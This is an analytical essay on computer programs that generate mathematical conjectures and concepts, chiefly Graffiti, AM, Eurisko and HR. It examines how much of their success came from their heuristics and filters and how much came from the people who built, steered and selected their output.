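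In 1991 Fajtlowicz and DeLaVina tried generating the examples automatically with a procedure named Autograph, which built new graphs by applying standard operations to a few simple ones. They tested conjectures that held for these graphs against a collection of mostly earlier counterexamples. The graphs that refuted the conjectures were very special ones, such as the Petersen graph, the smallest graph with three edges at every vertex and no cycle shorter than five. Graph theorists know the Petersen graph well because it is a counterexample to so many plausible statements. The people who stocked Graffiti's database had built some of this knowledge into it, and Autograph's simple operations did not reproduce it.

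### Counterexamples between runs

In the 1980s, Fajtlowicz added counterexamples and reran the program for a few rounds, then announced some of the surviving conjectures. One graph can determine whether a bound stays on the list, so his choice of counterexample affected what the program produced next. The preface to DIMACS's *Graphs and Discovery*, a volume from a working group on computer-generated conjectures, records a dispute over this step. Pierre Hansen, whose group built a rival program called AutoGraphiX, says that people obtained the conjectures with Graffiti, so Graffiti did not make them. Fajtlowicz answers that the counterexamples are added between rounds.

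Of the tasks people did for Graffiti, supplying counterexamples is among the easiest to automate. In 1989, Fajtlowicz described a procedure that searched for them by adding and removing edges. Brewster and colleagues checked every small graph.

Around 2001 he also drew up rules that left a human user little discretion. In her paper on Graffiti.pc, DeLaVina describes a modified version that Barbara Chervenka, an undergraduate, followed in her final project. The example set begins with a single vertex, and the student has to settle the first conjecture on the list. If it is false, she adds a counterexample with the fewest possible vertices and, among those, the fewest edges. If it is true, she looks for a description of exactly those graphs for which the two sides are equal, in terms that let a computer recognise them efficiently. If she finds one, she excludes those graphs from then on. Otherwise,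 she goes on to the next conjecture.

Over the whole project, part of which came before the rules, Chervenka looked at more than 80 conjectures and resolved almost half. The rules specified which conjecture to work on and which graph to add, but not which invariant to study. Hers was the number of vertices that belong to every largest independent set.

### The bipartite-number run

DeLaVina's Graffiti.pc search for lower bounds on the bipartite number shows how many settings a person has to choose even under the Dalmatian heuristic.

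| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Quantity to bound | Bipartite number |
| Direction | Lower bounds |
| Class of graphs | Connected graphs |
| Invariants | Most of the 128 from her earlier demonstrations |
| Operations on one term | Nine, including halving, taking a third, square root and rounding up |
| Operations on two terms | Addition, multiplication and powers |
| Graphs for testing improvement | About 200 |
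| Graphs for testing truth | About 40,000 |
| Minimum touch number | 10 |
| End of the run | By hand, after about 70 hours |

She chose the bipartite number as the target for this run because her colleague Bill Waller was interested in one of Graffiti's earlier conjectures, number 747, that the average distance in a connected graph is at most half the bipartite number.

The results reflect the choice of operations. One accepted bound is that the bipartite number is at least the independence number plus a third of the diameter, rounded up. Another adds the largest distance between vertices of minimum degree to the reciprocal of the remainder when the number of vertices is divided by the largest degree in the complement. The heuristic accepted both because each improved on the other bounds for some stored graph, though only the first looks like something a graph theorist would have written.

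DeLaVina sent 18 conjectures to a mailing list of Fajtlowicz's graduate students and a few colleagues. Sixteen were the program's accepted bounds. Another, which she and Waller soon refuted, was a by-product of the program's check for transitivity. The last was the discarded bound that Waller had asked for. Under that bound, the bipartite number is at least twice the radius, plus the largest number of mutually unjoined neighbours of any vertex, minus 2. Waller had proved it with 5 in place of 2. DeLaVina reports proofs of four of the sixteen accepted bounds, one of which Fajtlowicz had published years before.

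Another discarded conjecture, like Waller's, proved useful. It came up while one of DeLaVina's other students was studying the number of triangles in a graph. Because of a numerical error, Graffiti.pc for a time ranked this bound among its best: the number of triangles is at most a third of the number of vertices multiplied by the largest number of triangles that meet at one vertex. The bound did not make the final list, but the student saw that it was true and used it to prove that a graph with at most eight edges has at most five triangles.

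DeLaVina stopped the bipartite-number run before it reached Bingo, and the choice of when to stop can change what the program reports. In a run on trees (connected graphs without cycles), she asked for lower bounds on the path covering number, the smallest number of separate paths that together contain every vertex. The program first accepted a bound based on how many vertices lie at an even distance from a given vertex. Several hours later it replaced this with a stronger bound, twice the independence number minus the number of vertices. If she had stopped after the first hour or two, her list would have contained the weaker bound. She stopped the run after a day, when 120 trees still had no exact bound, and reported only the conjectures with the highest touch numbers.

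### Forever and Whatever

In two short-lived versions from 1990, Fajtlowicz gave the program more freedom without giving it a stricter filter. One, the prolific interim version Forever, built pairs of algebraic expressions and looked for any relation between them that held for the chosen graphs. The other, Whatever, also defined its own classes of graphs. When it found an inequality whose two sides were equal for a set percentage of the stored graphs, it treated the graphs where they were equal as a possible new class. If it didn't already have an equivalent class, it kept the new one, picked a wider class for the echo filter, and made conjectures about the new class.

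Whatever found, for example, the class of graphs whose smallest eigenvalue occurs only once. (A graph's eigenvalues are numbers computed from a table of which vertices are joined.) Planning this version led to many discussions between Fajtlowicz and his students about what makes a class interesting. But Whatever made even more conjectures than Forever, and Fajtlowicz soon dropped both. None of their conjectures entered *Written on the Wall*, the list in which he published most of Graffiti's output.

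DeLaVina's class notes record one conjecture from each version. The conjectures concern the matching number, the largest number of edges one can choose so that no two share a vertex. Forever produced the conjecture that the minimum degree of a graph is at most twice the matching number. To prove this, suppose a largest such set has m edges, which together have 2m ends. If some vertex is not one of these ends, all its neighbours are, because otherwise one could add another edge to the set. That vertex therefore has degree at most 2m. If every vertex is an end, the graph has only 2m vertices, so every degree is less than 2m.

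Whatever's conjecture was that the minimum degree of a bipartite graph, whose vertices divide into two groups with no edge inside either group, is at most its matching number. The same argument proves it, since each chosen edge has only one end in the group opposite a given vertex. Both conjectures are true and tidy, and Whatever's halves the bound for a class of graphs that mathematicians care about.

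Forever and Whatever come close to a natural experiment, because they had the same author as the versions before and after them and worked on the same kind of table. If familiar invariants were enough to make a program's conjectures worth publishing, some of theirs should have reached the list. None did, because there were too many for Fajtlowicz to go through. The 1980s version had kept the number down by allowing only a few short types of formula, and the Dalmatian heuristic later did so by accepting only conjectures that improved on the existing ones.

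We can learn less about quality from the experiment. Nobody reports comparing a sample of Forever's conjectures with a sample of the published ones, and the two that survive in DeLaVina's notes suggest that some of Forever's were good. Fajtlowicz also changed several things at once and moved on within months because he had a better idea. Whatever's failure also doesn't show that a program can't define interesting classes, since a reader would have had to find them among all the others. Fajtlowicz and DeLaVina evidently thought the idea worth keeping, because they later combined it with the Dalmatian heuristic in a procedure named Arbolito.

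### What Fajtlowicz announced

Even the versions he kept produced more conjectures than Fajtlowicz was willing to publish. He announced the first 18 at a combinatorics conference in 1986, and they became numbers 1 to 18 of *Written on the Wall*, which he sent to interested researchers by post and later by email. He could not estimate the conjectures' value, and he did not want to send out too many that were true but trivial. A mathematician can often recognise a trivial statement by finding a short proof, but Fajtlowicz had no comparable test for value when deciding what to announce.

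DeLaVina later re-enacted this choice. She took the 115 conjectures about sums of invariants that had passed two of the old filters and set aside those that were already known or plainly uninteresting. She sent the other 92 to Fajtlowicz and asked him to select some in the spirit of the 1980s. He marked five within thirty minutes. DeLaVina added two more and sent all seven to the mailing list, along with the six she had found interesting in an earlier run.

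In half an hour, Fajtlowicz passed over 87 of the 92 remaining conjectures, far more than one would expect from a light check of the program's work. His reasons for most of these decisions are not on record. Of the seven new conjectures, two were true and easy to prove, including the one that the diameter is at most the independence number plus the radius. Waller refuted a third soon after the list went out, and he and DeLaVina refuted a fourth within a couple of days. A quick exercise years later is weak evidence about Fajtlowicz's judgment in the 1980s, but it shows how much of the selection he still did by eye.

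Fajtlowicz also did not select mainly for truth. In his paper on fullerenes, he writes that the correctness of conjectures was "hardly ever the main issue" in developing Graffiti.

### What readers did with the list

*Written on the Wall* and its extensions ran to conjecture number 1,005, leaving other mathematicians to decide which conjectures deserved weeks of work. DeLaVina counted roughly eighty papers, about one for every dozen conjectures, but they are not evenly spread. At least three prove that the radius is at most the independence number, while hundreds of conjectures may have attracted little or no published work. Fajtlowicz, his students and their colleagues wrote some of the eighty, so not all of them came from independent readers.

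Most of the papers concern the 1980s version, in which the filters were cruder and Fajtlowicz picked conjectures from long lists. That version produced the first 746 numbered conjectures, about three quarters of the total, and mathematicians had had longer to work on them when DeLaVina counted the papers. The count is therefore weak evidence that Fajtlowicz chose conjectures better than the Dalmatian heuristic did.

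The refutations by Brewster and colleagues show how uneven the list was. They refuted more than 40 conjectures, some of which failed on only one graph out of more than 12 million. Another, which related the independence number to the number and average of the graph's nonnegative eigenvalues, failed on about 1.7 million, or roughly one in seven, although it had passed both the program's filters and Fajtlowicz's selection.

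A false conjecture could still be worth a paper. Brewster and colleagues looked closely at the conjectures with fewer than ten counterexamples, expecting that some might be true apart from those few exceptions. For four of them they found the opposite, a pattern that produced infinitely many counterexamples. Bollobás and Riordan (1998), in *On some conjectures of Graffiti*, proved one conjecture about chromatic numbers and disproved four. (The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that allows every edge to join vertices of different colours.)

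Chemists judged conjectures by a different standard from mathematicians. Graffiti conjectured that a fullerene always has at least as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Patrick Fowler, an expert on these molecules, found a counterexample with 628 atoms, which refuted the conjecture mathematically, but he suggested that it was essentially correct for a chemist's purposes.

### Larson's relevance argument

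Readers could pick out good conjectures only if the list contained some, and Larson thinks he knows why Graffiti's did. His explanation has several steps:

1. A new statement matters to research if settling it would help to answer an existing question.
2. Mathematicians already want bounds on certain invariants. The independence number, for instance, is very slow to compute for large graphs, and good bounds can speed up the computation.
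3. Graffiti is likely to produce such bounds. In later versions the user names the invariant. In earlier versions, many of the stored invariants were ones that mathematicians wanted to bound, so even an inequality that was not written as a bound often implied one.
4. Programs without this aim, including Wang's Program II and Lenat's AM, produced no research conjectures.
5. If someone had given Graffiti only strictly novel invariants, on which nobody wanted bounds, it is hard to see how its conjectures would have interested mathematicians.

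An example of the third step is subtracting the radius from both sides of "the diameter is at most the independence number plus the radius" to get a lower bound on the independence number.

Larson concludes that relevance was a key reason for Graffiti's success. He adds in a footnote that Fajtlowicz disagrees with this explanation, but does not give Fajtlowicz's reasons.

Part of the argument is true by definition, because a program that bounds popular invariants will do well almost automatically by Larson's standard for a research conjecture. The papers are better evidence, because mathematicians' decisions to write them didn't depend on his definition. The failure of the geometry conjectures also supports his argument.

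The claim about strictly novel invariants is harder to assess, because nobody ran that experiment. Fajtlowicz did give Graffiti many unfamiliar concepts. The conjectures that Brewster and colleagues tested involve "gravity matrices" and "heliotropic plants" (a class of graphs), and the paper has a long glossary of such terms. Some of the unusual invariants attracted strong mathematicians.

Erdős, Fajtlowicz and Staton (1991), in *Degree sequences in triangle-free graphs*, studied a conjecture that the chromatic number of a triangle-free graph is at most the number of vertices that share its most common degree. They proved that two colours are enough if no degree occurs more than twice. They also proved that every triangle-free graph is contained in another in which no degree occurs more than three times. The conjecture is therefore false, because triangle-free graphs can require any number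 of colours.

Another example is the residue, which is computed from a graph's degrees. One deletes the largest degree, d, subtracts 1 from each of the next d largest, and repeats until only zeros remain. The residue is the number of zeros. For four vertices joined in a row, the degrees 2, 2, 1, 1 become 1, 1, 0 and then 0, 0, so the residue is 2, the same as the independence number. The residue is never larger than the independence number and is much easier to compute. DIMACS lists a paper by Jerrold Griggs and Daniel Kleitman on these two invariants among the work that Graffiti's conjectures inspired.

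In both cases the inequality relates an unusual quantity to one that graph theorists had studied for decades. This fits a modest version of Larson's claim, in which one side of the inequality must already matter but the other can be new. The program still contributes under this version, because people who want to bound the independence number may not know which quantities to use. Sorting all eighty papers by the invariants they discuss would test the claim better than a few examples can.

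But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because Forever and Whatever also had access to invariants that mathematicians wanted to bound, and nothing from them reached the list. Graffiti also needed strict enough selection, which came partly from its filters and partly from Fajtlowicz.

Larson allows that a program might make research conjectures without getting its concepts from mathematicians or knowing any existing problems. But he would not expect it to, because it would first have to rediscover the concepts those problems involve.

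## Programs that invent their own concepts: AM and HR

AM and HR rediscovered some of the concepts that appear in mathematicians' problems. Graffiti's main versions only combined invariants that people had programmed, but AM and HR defined new concepts and then made conjectures about them, so they chose part of their vocabulary themselves. How much of this to credit to the programs depends on how much their programmers had already built into the starting concepts and the rules for making new ones.

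### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat (1976) gave AM 115 starting concepts that he describes as ones children grasp before they understand number. They included sets, lists, equality and the composition of two operations, but not numbers or proof. AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots, including its definition, examples, generalizations and worth (a number from 0 to 1,000). Most slots were blank at the start, and all AM did was fill them in. Filling in a slot could produce a new concept with blank slots of its own.

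AM kept an agenda of tasks waiting to run, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task came with reasons, each reason had a numerical rating, and AM always ran the task with the highest total priority. Some of AM's heuristics, or rules of thumb, proposed tasks, some carried them out, and others rated the results.

AM derived numbers from equality. It looked for examples of equal sets and found very few, so it applied a heuristic for weakening any test that nearly everything fails. The weaker test was whether two collections have the same size. A rule called Canonize then replaced every element with the same symbol, T, so that any collection of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these strings of Ts "Numbers". AM went on to find multiplication and, by inverting it, the divisors of a number. Another heuristic, for examining the inputs that give a function extreme values, led AM to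 the numbers with very few divisors, which include the primes.

AM also explored the opposite extreme from primes, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12. Lenat thought this concept far less valuable than the primes and disliked seeing AM spend time on it. But AM kept rating it highly and found a regularity in how these numbers factor, and Lenat worked out a small theory about them. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. This is the best evidence in the thesis that AM's ratings reflected some taste beyond Lenat's own opinions, because AM rated the concept higher than he did and Ramanujan had also chosen to study it. Lenat counted only two such moments, and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

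AM's best run took about an hour of computing and 200 tasks, and ended with some 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. The losers included the set of even primes, and AM sometimes composed the operation Compose with itself over and over. He wrote that AM could not discover any "'new-to-Mankind' mathematics purely on its own", but elsewhere in the thesis he said that a couple of AM's ideas were new. One was that you can make any angle up to 180 degrees, to within a degree, by adding two angles whose sizes in degrees are prime (he counted 0 and 1 as prime here). Lenat called this application of Goldbach's conjecture esoteric.

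### How one name spread interest

A user could interrupt AM and name a concept, which marked it as interesting. Colton and colleagues counted 43 heuristics for rating concepts and found that 33 of them base a concept's interest on the interest of something else. Heuristic 16, for example, rates a concept as interesting if it is closely related to a very interesting one.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose division, the number of divisors, prime numbers and the union of two sets each have a worth of 200. The user then names division, which raises its worth to 800. If a concept's close relatives get three quarters of its worth, the number of divisors rises to 600, and prime numbers, which are defined by their number of divisors, rise to 450. The union of sets stays at 200. AM will now run tasks about primes before tasks about unions, although it has no new information about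 either.

Two more heuristics can then let concepts and conjectures raise each other's ratings. If AM makes a conjecture about division, heuristic 65 rates the conjecture as interesting because division is. Heuristic 9 rates a concept as interesting if there are interesting conjectures about it, so division's rating can rise again, along with the rating of any other concept in the conjecture. By then, it is hard to tell which ratings began with a person's choice and which AM based on its own examples.

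Colton and colleagues conclude that AM relied heavily on its user, because it could invent only about 170 concepts before it ran out of space. But Lenat describes all the runs in his thesis as totally unguided, and estimates that good guidance would only have made AM two or three times as fast. Perhaps he didn't count naming concepts as guidance. His chart of the best run lists renamed concepts under the names the user gave them, such as Square for the one AM had called Self-Times. The program itself could help settle the question, since White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes finding Lenat's files in a public archive from Stanford in November 2023.

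### Lenat's experiments on AM

Lenat also experimented with changing parts of AM. These experiments are unusually useful because they separate the effects of the ratings he typed in, the ratings AM calculated, and the starting concepts.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept given a worth of 200 | Same main discoveries in the same order, but about three times as slowly |
| Every concept, old or new, held at 200 throughout | A delay that grew during the run, with sudden jumps between unrelated topics |
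| Next task picked at random from the top 20 | About three times as slow |
| Top task and a random task in turn | Rate of discovery fell by less than half |
| Next task picked at random from the whole agenda, no task ever dropped, starting worths of 200 | At least a hundred times as slow |
| Priority set by the number of reasons, ignoring their ratings | Whole classes of useful tasks never ran |
| Equality removed | AM never reached numbers |
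| Cartesian product added (all pairs with one element from each of two sets) | AM found multiplication by a new route and spent longer on it |
| Points, lines, angles and triangles added, with no new heuristics | AM found congruent and similar triangles |

The first experiment is evidence that Lenat did not lead AM to its discoveries by giving the right concepts high ratings at the start. When every concept started with a worth of 200, AM searched aimlessly for long periods. Most worths still ended up close to their values in the original run, so Lenat's initial numbers saved time but did not determine the direction of the search.

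The ratings that AM calculated during a run mattered much more. When AM chose tasks at random from the whole agenda, it slowed by a factor of a hundred or more, and Lenat judged that its apparent intelligence had "totally collapsed". A normal run ended for lack of memory after about 200 tasks, so a program that slow would find almost nothing. The exact order of the top tasks mattered less, since choosing at random from the top 20 slowed AM by only a factor of three.

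No rating could make up for the loss of Equality, however. Without it, AM spent its time on varieties of lists and sets and produced many boring results about them. Lenat chose to remove Equality because he knew it was a key concept, and he expected removing a less central one to do less damage. The experiment shows only that at least one of AM's 115 starting concepts was indispensable.

Lenat did not test the heuristics systematically. He had added some of them to fix particular faults, so removing them would only bring the faults back. He also couldn't record what each one contributed, because many were combined in large pieces of code. The experiment with random choice doesn't show what the heuristics contributed either, since they were still proposing the tasks and making the concepts. Lenat also judged each run by how soon it reached discoveries he already recognised, so a run that made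 good but unfamiliar discoveries might have looked like a failure.

### The dispute over where the credit belongs

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider fault in artificial intelligence research, building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance and asked, among other things, how the tidy list of rules in Lenat's thesis corresponded to the code. Lenat conceded that some of his descriptions were sloppy and that AM had about 150 rules, some very big, when counted as separate pieces of code. He maintained that he had described the control structure accurately.

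This matters for the question of taste because if readers can't tell exactly what the rules did, they can't tell whether general principles or some detail of the code led AM to the primes. Lenat and Brown replied to the critique in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They still call the heuristics AM's source of power, but they give a "crucial and unique role" to the way a program represents its concepts.

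AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that AM made new concepts largely by altering these programs, for example by composing two of them or dropping an argument. John McCarthy had designed Lisp to have deep ties to mathematics, so small changes to the definition of a useful mathematical concept had a high chance of producing another useful one.

For example, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of the two lists are equal. Deleting the words "their first elements are equal and" turns this definition into a test of whether two lists have the same length, which is the idea behind counting. If sets were stored as, say, pictures, a random change of the same size would probably produce nonsense.

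If most of the candidates are good, even a weak filter will let good ones through. Lenat and Brown's explanation therefore attributes part of AM's success to the vocabulary Lisp provided, rather than to the heuristics that selected among candidates. McCarthy chose some of that vocabulary when he designed Lisp, long before AM.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was a partial test of this explanation. He thought AM had stalled because it could not invent new heuristics for the subjects it discovered, so he tried to make heuristics another subject for Eurisko to explore. The kinds of change that had worked on mathematical definitions "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules". Lenat then designed a new language for heuristics, which spread each rule over dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, and he reported that small changes then usually produced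 meaningful variants. The same method of making changes had failed in one language and worked in another that Lenat had designed to suit it. But he changed much else during the six-year project, so this is only rough support for his explanation.

In *Lenat's AM program*, the computer scientist Dietterich (1987) complained that nobody had properly tested this account or any of the others. By then Lenat had credited AM's success first to heuristics and then to representation, and had attributed its limits to a lack of general knowledge about the world. Dietterich hypothesized instead that AM's operations for making concepts produced a space dense in interesting ones, in which case neither clever heuristics nor Lisp would matter much. He pointed to Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had used a small set of operations that didn't alter the internal code of any concept.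 By applying them by brute force, Shen had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other concepts.

Shen's result is hard to reconcile with the view that AM needed Lisp to reach arithmetic, but it doesn't show that selection is unnecessary. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, points out that a single round starting from a short list produces few enough concepts to try them all. Once a program feeds its new concepts back in, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of rounds. AM went only a few levels beyond its starting concepts, and at that depth trying every concept may work nearly as well as selecting among them.

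Haase, who had partly rebuilt AM, gave a less flattering account of its most famous step than Lenat did. The rule Canonize ran only once, to make the strings of Ts. It could recognise only a handful of ways of grouping lists, fixed in advance, and it could not reuse the concept it produced. AM had a set of strings with convenient properties, and in Haase's view Lenat connected them to the idea of number when he named them. One could reply that the strings behave like numbers whatever anyone calls them, and AM did go on to find multiplication and primes among them. Haase's point about design is stronger, because a rule that works exactly once, at the step where the program most needs it, looks more like something written for that step than a general principle of discovery.

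Lenat originally emphasized large numbers of heuristics. Larson counters that Graffiti never used more than four filters, yet made conjectures in graph theory, number theory and chemistry. The comparison isn't quite fair to AM, since four filters were enough for Graffiti partly because people had already given it the concepts.

### HR's production rules and ratings

HR started with much less than AM. In number theory, it often began with only the whole numbers, their divisors and multiplication. It stores each concept as a table of examples and makes new concepts by transforming the tables with production rules. *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) describes seven general production rules and three more that depend on the order of the numbers.

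Two of the rules are enough to produce the primes from a table of divisors. The table lists each number beside each of its divisors, so 4 appears with 1, 2 and 4. The rule "size" counts the divisors, which gives 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 for the numbers from 1 to 5. The rule "split" keeps the numbers with exactly two divisors, which in this range are 2, 3 and 5.

People contributed more than the short list of starting concepts. Colton and colleagues say they derived the production rules by studying the kinds of concepts that already occur in mathematics. "Size" and "split" are included because mathematicians often count things and single out objects with a given count.

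HR builds on the concepts that score best. Each score combines eight measures, weighted by the user. One measure, novelty, depends on how a concept sorts the examples. The concept of square numbers, for instance, sorts the integers into squares and non-squares, and it scores badly on novelty if many earlier concepts sort them the same way. A user with a specific goal can instead supply the correct sorting of some objects and have HR score concepts by how closely they match it.

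HR's conjectures also affect the ratings. In group theory, the study of sets with a multiplication that obeys certain rules, HR made the concept of an element a for which a ∗ a = a. The concept's table matched the one for the identity element, which leaves every element it multiplies unchanged, so HR conjectured that the two concepts are the same. It passed the statement to a separate theorem prover, Otter, which proved it easily. HR scores a conjecture by how surprising it is and, if Otter proves it, by the length of the proof, then uses these scores to re-rate the concepts involved. If Otter fails, another program looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, HR adds it to its examples and recalculates everything.

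AM's heuristics also let conjectures raise the worth of concepts, but HR's loop adds a proof or a counterexample, which the ratings didn't include before. The user still decides how much a long proof should count. The loop can't explain HR's results with integer sequences in Colton and colleagues' paper, because for that work they turned off the parts of the program that make conjectures in this way and try to prove them.

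### New sequences and old ones

HR's developers used it to look for sequences missing from the *Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, which Neil Sloane had been compiling for 35 years. In one ten-minute run, HR produced 233 sequences. The encyclopedia, which then held about 54,000, already contained 51 of them, including 14 of the 120 it classed as fundamental. The developers rejected 45 of the remaining 182 as finite or too specialised, and thought the other 137 worth investigating.

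Of the 233 sequences, 51 were already known, which is good evidence that HR makes the kind of concept people care about. But it doesn't show that the ratings were responsible. HR found 40 of the 51 in the first minute, when its concepts were still simple. In another test, HR had only the starting concepts and production rules needed to define the sum of a number's divisors, and its first 14 sequences were all in the encyclopedia. Dietterich's hypothesis would predict this, with the production rules generating mostly good concepts before the ratings have much effect. A run that picked concepts at random would have been a useful comparison.

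HR also drew on people's judgments when it related its inventions to known sequences. For the numbers that have a square number of divisors, it found 3,605 apparent subsequences in the encyclopedia. Requiring at least three shared terms cut these to 390. When HR instead kept only the subsequences that the encyclopedia had already labelled "nice", 34 remained.

In their survey of discovery programs, Colton and colleagues called the 14 missing sequences HR's biggest success so far, though their paper on integer sequences gives the total as 17. The researchers chose which candidates to investigate and submit, and the encyclopedia's standard for entry was not very high. For example, A036433 in the OEIS, the encyclopedia's online version, is an HR sequence of numbers that contain their own number of divisors as a digit, such as 14, which has four divisors. The sequence would be different in a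 base other than ten.

HR's best-known invention is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by their number of divisors. For example, 8 and 10 each have four divisors, but only 8 is divisible by 4. Colton noticed the sequence before he knew its definition, because it mixed odd and even numbers with no obvious pattern. He then proved several theorems about it, including that every odd refactorable number is a square, and said that HR had done only the easy part by inventing the concept. A few months after he submitted his paper, Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper told him that they had defined the same numbers in 1990 and called them tau numbers. HR found the numbers independently, so the rediscovery is still some evidence that it can find concepts that mathematicians would choose.

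One of HR's conjectures about these numbers amounts to saying that no square refactorable number is also divisible by one less than its number of divisors. This fails for 36,360,900, which has 135 divisors and is divisible by both 135 and 134. HR had data only on the numbers up to 100, which include just three refactorable squares (1, 9 and 36), so it had very little evidence for the conjecture.

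Mathematicians have done some further work on refactorable numbers. According to MathWorld's *Refactorable Number*, Zelinsky proved in 2002 that three consecutive integers can't all be refactorable. Colton made that conjecture himself, rather than getting it from HR.

HR's developers regard such results as additions to number theory. Larson accepts that HR's statements are new but doubts that they are research conjectures. He allows that settling them might advance an existing question, but HR's developers don't claim that it would. A mathematician who had written a paper on refactorable numbers called the concept not very interesting. He described it as natural and enjoyable recreational mathematics that was unlikely to lead to deep insights, and added that it takes very little for a concept to have papers written about it.

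Another result gives some idea of how difficult HR's theorems are. If the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of its divisors. The proof uses the fact that the sum splits into one factor for each prime that divides the number, so it can be prime only if the number is a power of a single prime p. The sum is then 1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ, which has k + 1 terms, one for each divisor. If k + 1 is composite, the terms can be split into equal groups, so the sum factors. With p = 2 and six terms, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = (1 + 2 + 4)(1 + 8) = 63. The theorem is neat and not immediately obvious, but a competent mathematician can prove it in minutes.

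Another former mathematician proposed a baseline for HR, which was to take ten simple properties of a whole number, such as its number of divisors or the sum of its prime factors, and join them in pairs with relations like "equals" and "divides". He guessed that at least a tenth of the results would be about as new and interesting as the refactorable numbers were. If he is right, HR's ratings contributed little to its most famous find. The experiment would be easy to run, but people would again have to decide which results are interesting.

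### AM, HR and Graffiti compared

| | AM | HR | Graffiti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vocabulary | 115 concepts chosen by Lenat, written in Lisp | A few basic concepts or axioms, with production rules modelled on existing mathematics | Invariants chosen and programmed by people |
| Concepts the program made | About 200 in its best run | Hundreds in ten minutes | Mostly algebraic combinations of invariants |
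| Steering | The user could name concepts and change their ratings during a run | The user set weights and limits beforehand, and the authors picked from the output | People chose invariants and counterexamples, and Fajtlowicz picked conjectures to announce |
| What mathematicians took up | No new mathematics that AM found on its own | 17 encyclopedia entries and some work on refactorable numbers | About eighty papers |

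Graffiti had the least freedom to invent concepts of the three programs and the most influence on mathematics. This fits Larson's view that conjectures attract mathematicians when they concern quantities mathematicians already study. But the programs differ in too many other ways to conclude that this restriction was the cause. A mathematician wrote Graffiti and sent its conjectures directly to experts, whereas AM and HR began as projects in artificial intelligence, and Lenat was as interested in modelling how people do mathematics as in adding to it. The programs also worked mainly in different subjects. Elementary number theory is much older than graph theory, so a simple idea that a program finds there is more likely to be already known or unimportant.

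Even the last row of the table compares unlike things. Graffiti produced open problems, which someone could write a paper about by finding a proof or a counterexample. Readers of a new sequence must first find a question worth asking about it, as Colton did for the refactorable numbers. A fairer comparison would be to apply HR's production rules to a set of graph invariants to invent new ones, then send graph theorists conjectures about both the old and the new invariants without telling them which were which.

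## Arguments over whether the taste was the program's or its makers'

Until someone runs such a comparison, the dispute over Graffiti has to rest on its existing record. People can use that record to argue either that Fajtlowicz mechanized part of research taste or that mathematicians supplied all the taste and the program only did calculations for them. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that a sceptic can still say people made all of Graffiti's conjectures and used the program as a tool.

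### The case for mechanization

1. Graffiti's criteria for keeping a conjecture were explicit enough for a machine to apply.
2. The program applied them without anyone judging the statements one by one.
3. The same few rules worked in graph theory, number theory, geometry and chemistry.
4. Experts took up the output.
5. If a rule picks statements from a great many candidates, and experts then find those statements worth their time, the rule does part of the work of taste.
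6. Therefore, Fajtlowicz mechanized part of research taste.

Nobody disputes that the criteria were explicit. The two tests of the Dalmatian heuristic fit on half a page of code, which counts against Poincaré's claim that people can only feel the rules of choice, not state them. Barkeshli and colleagues count hand-coded rules like Graffiti's as reasons for a selection, though they would give more credit to a program that learned its own. But the Dalmatian heuristic specifies only when one bound improves on others. A mathematician may care about the bound for a different reason that nobody has written down.

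The claim that nobody judged the statements one by one is true of most rejections but not of the final choice. Colton reports in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that Fajtlowicz recorded a conjecture only if he couldn't prove it easily. When DeLaVina reran the 1980s version, the filters cut the list of sums by a factor of about 37 before anyone read it. Fajtlowicz then chose five of the 92 she sent him, which cut the list by a further factor of about 18. These factors don't measure difficulty, since deleting an inequality that follows from two others is tedious but takes no judgment.

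The rules may have "worked" in several subjects only in the sense that they ran there. Larson and Van Cleemput later applied the Dalmatian heuristic to matrices and to Chomp, a game in which players take turns eating biscuits from a rectangular board and try to avoid a poisoned one. They used the same algebraic operations throughout and didn't change the code. For Chomp, they stored 26 winning positions and had the program conjecture bounds on 12 measurements of a position, such as the number of biscuits on the diagonal. A player could then choose the move that left the opponent with a position satisfying the fewest of these bounds. Lenat had thought that a program working in several subjects would need separate heuristics for each, and Larson takes the range of subjects Graffiti worked in as proof that Lenat was wrong.

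But getting a program to run in a new subject is easier than getting good conjectures from it. Neither Larson nor Van Cleemput is a matrix theorist. They collected 17 invariants of symmetric matrices, some from their software and others from a reference book, and asked the program for upper bounds on the determinant. The first of its 11 conjectures was that the determinant is never more than the permanent, which is the same sum of products with every minus sign changed to a plus. This fails for the matrix with rows (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), whose determinant is 1 and whose permanent is −1. Larson and Van Cleemput presented the list only as an example of what the program can do, so its errors are weak evidence against the argument. Graffiti's geometry conjectures are a more serious problem, because they started no research. If the rules were the same in every subject and the reception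 differed, something other than the rules must explain the difference. The rules may still have been necessary in graph theory, where the conjectures did well.

The evidence that experts took up the output is strong, but their motives could have been mixed. Colton and Wiggins, in *Computational Creativity*, cite studies in which people were biased against work made by computers, but also anecdotal evidence that people admire the board games invented by a program called Ludi more because a computer invented them. Similar curiosity may have drawn some mathematicians to Graffiti. It is less likely to explain the work on conjecture 747, which states that the average distance is at most half the bipartite number. Pierre Hansen, of the rival AutoGraphiX group, proved it with his collaborators. They had a mathematical reason to care, because the conjecture implies Chung's theorem that the average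 distance is at most the independence number. The implication holds because neither of the two groups of vertices counted by the bipartite number can be larger than the independence number, so half the bipartite number can't be either.

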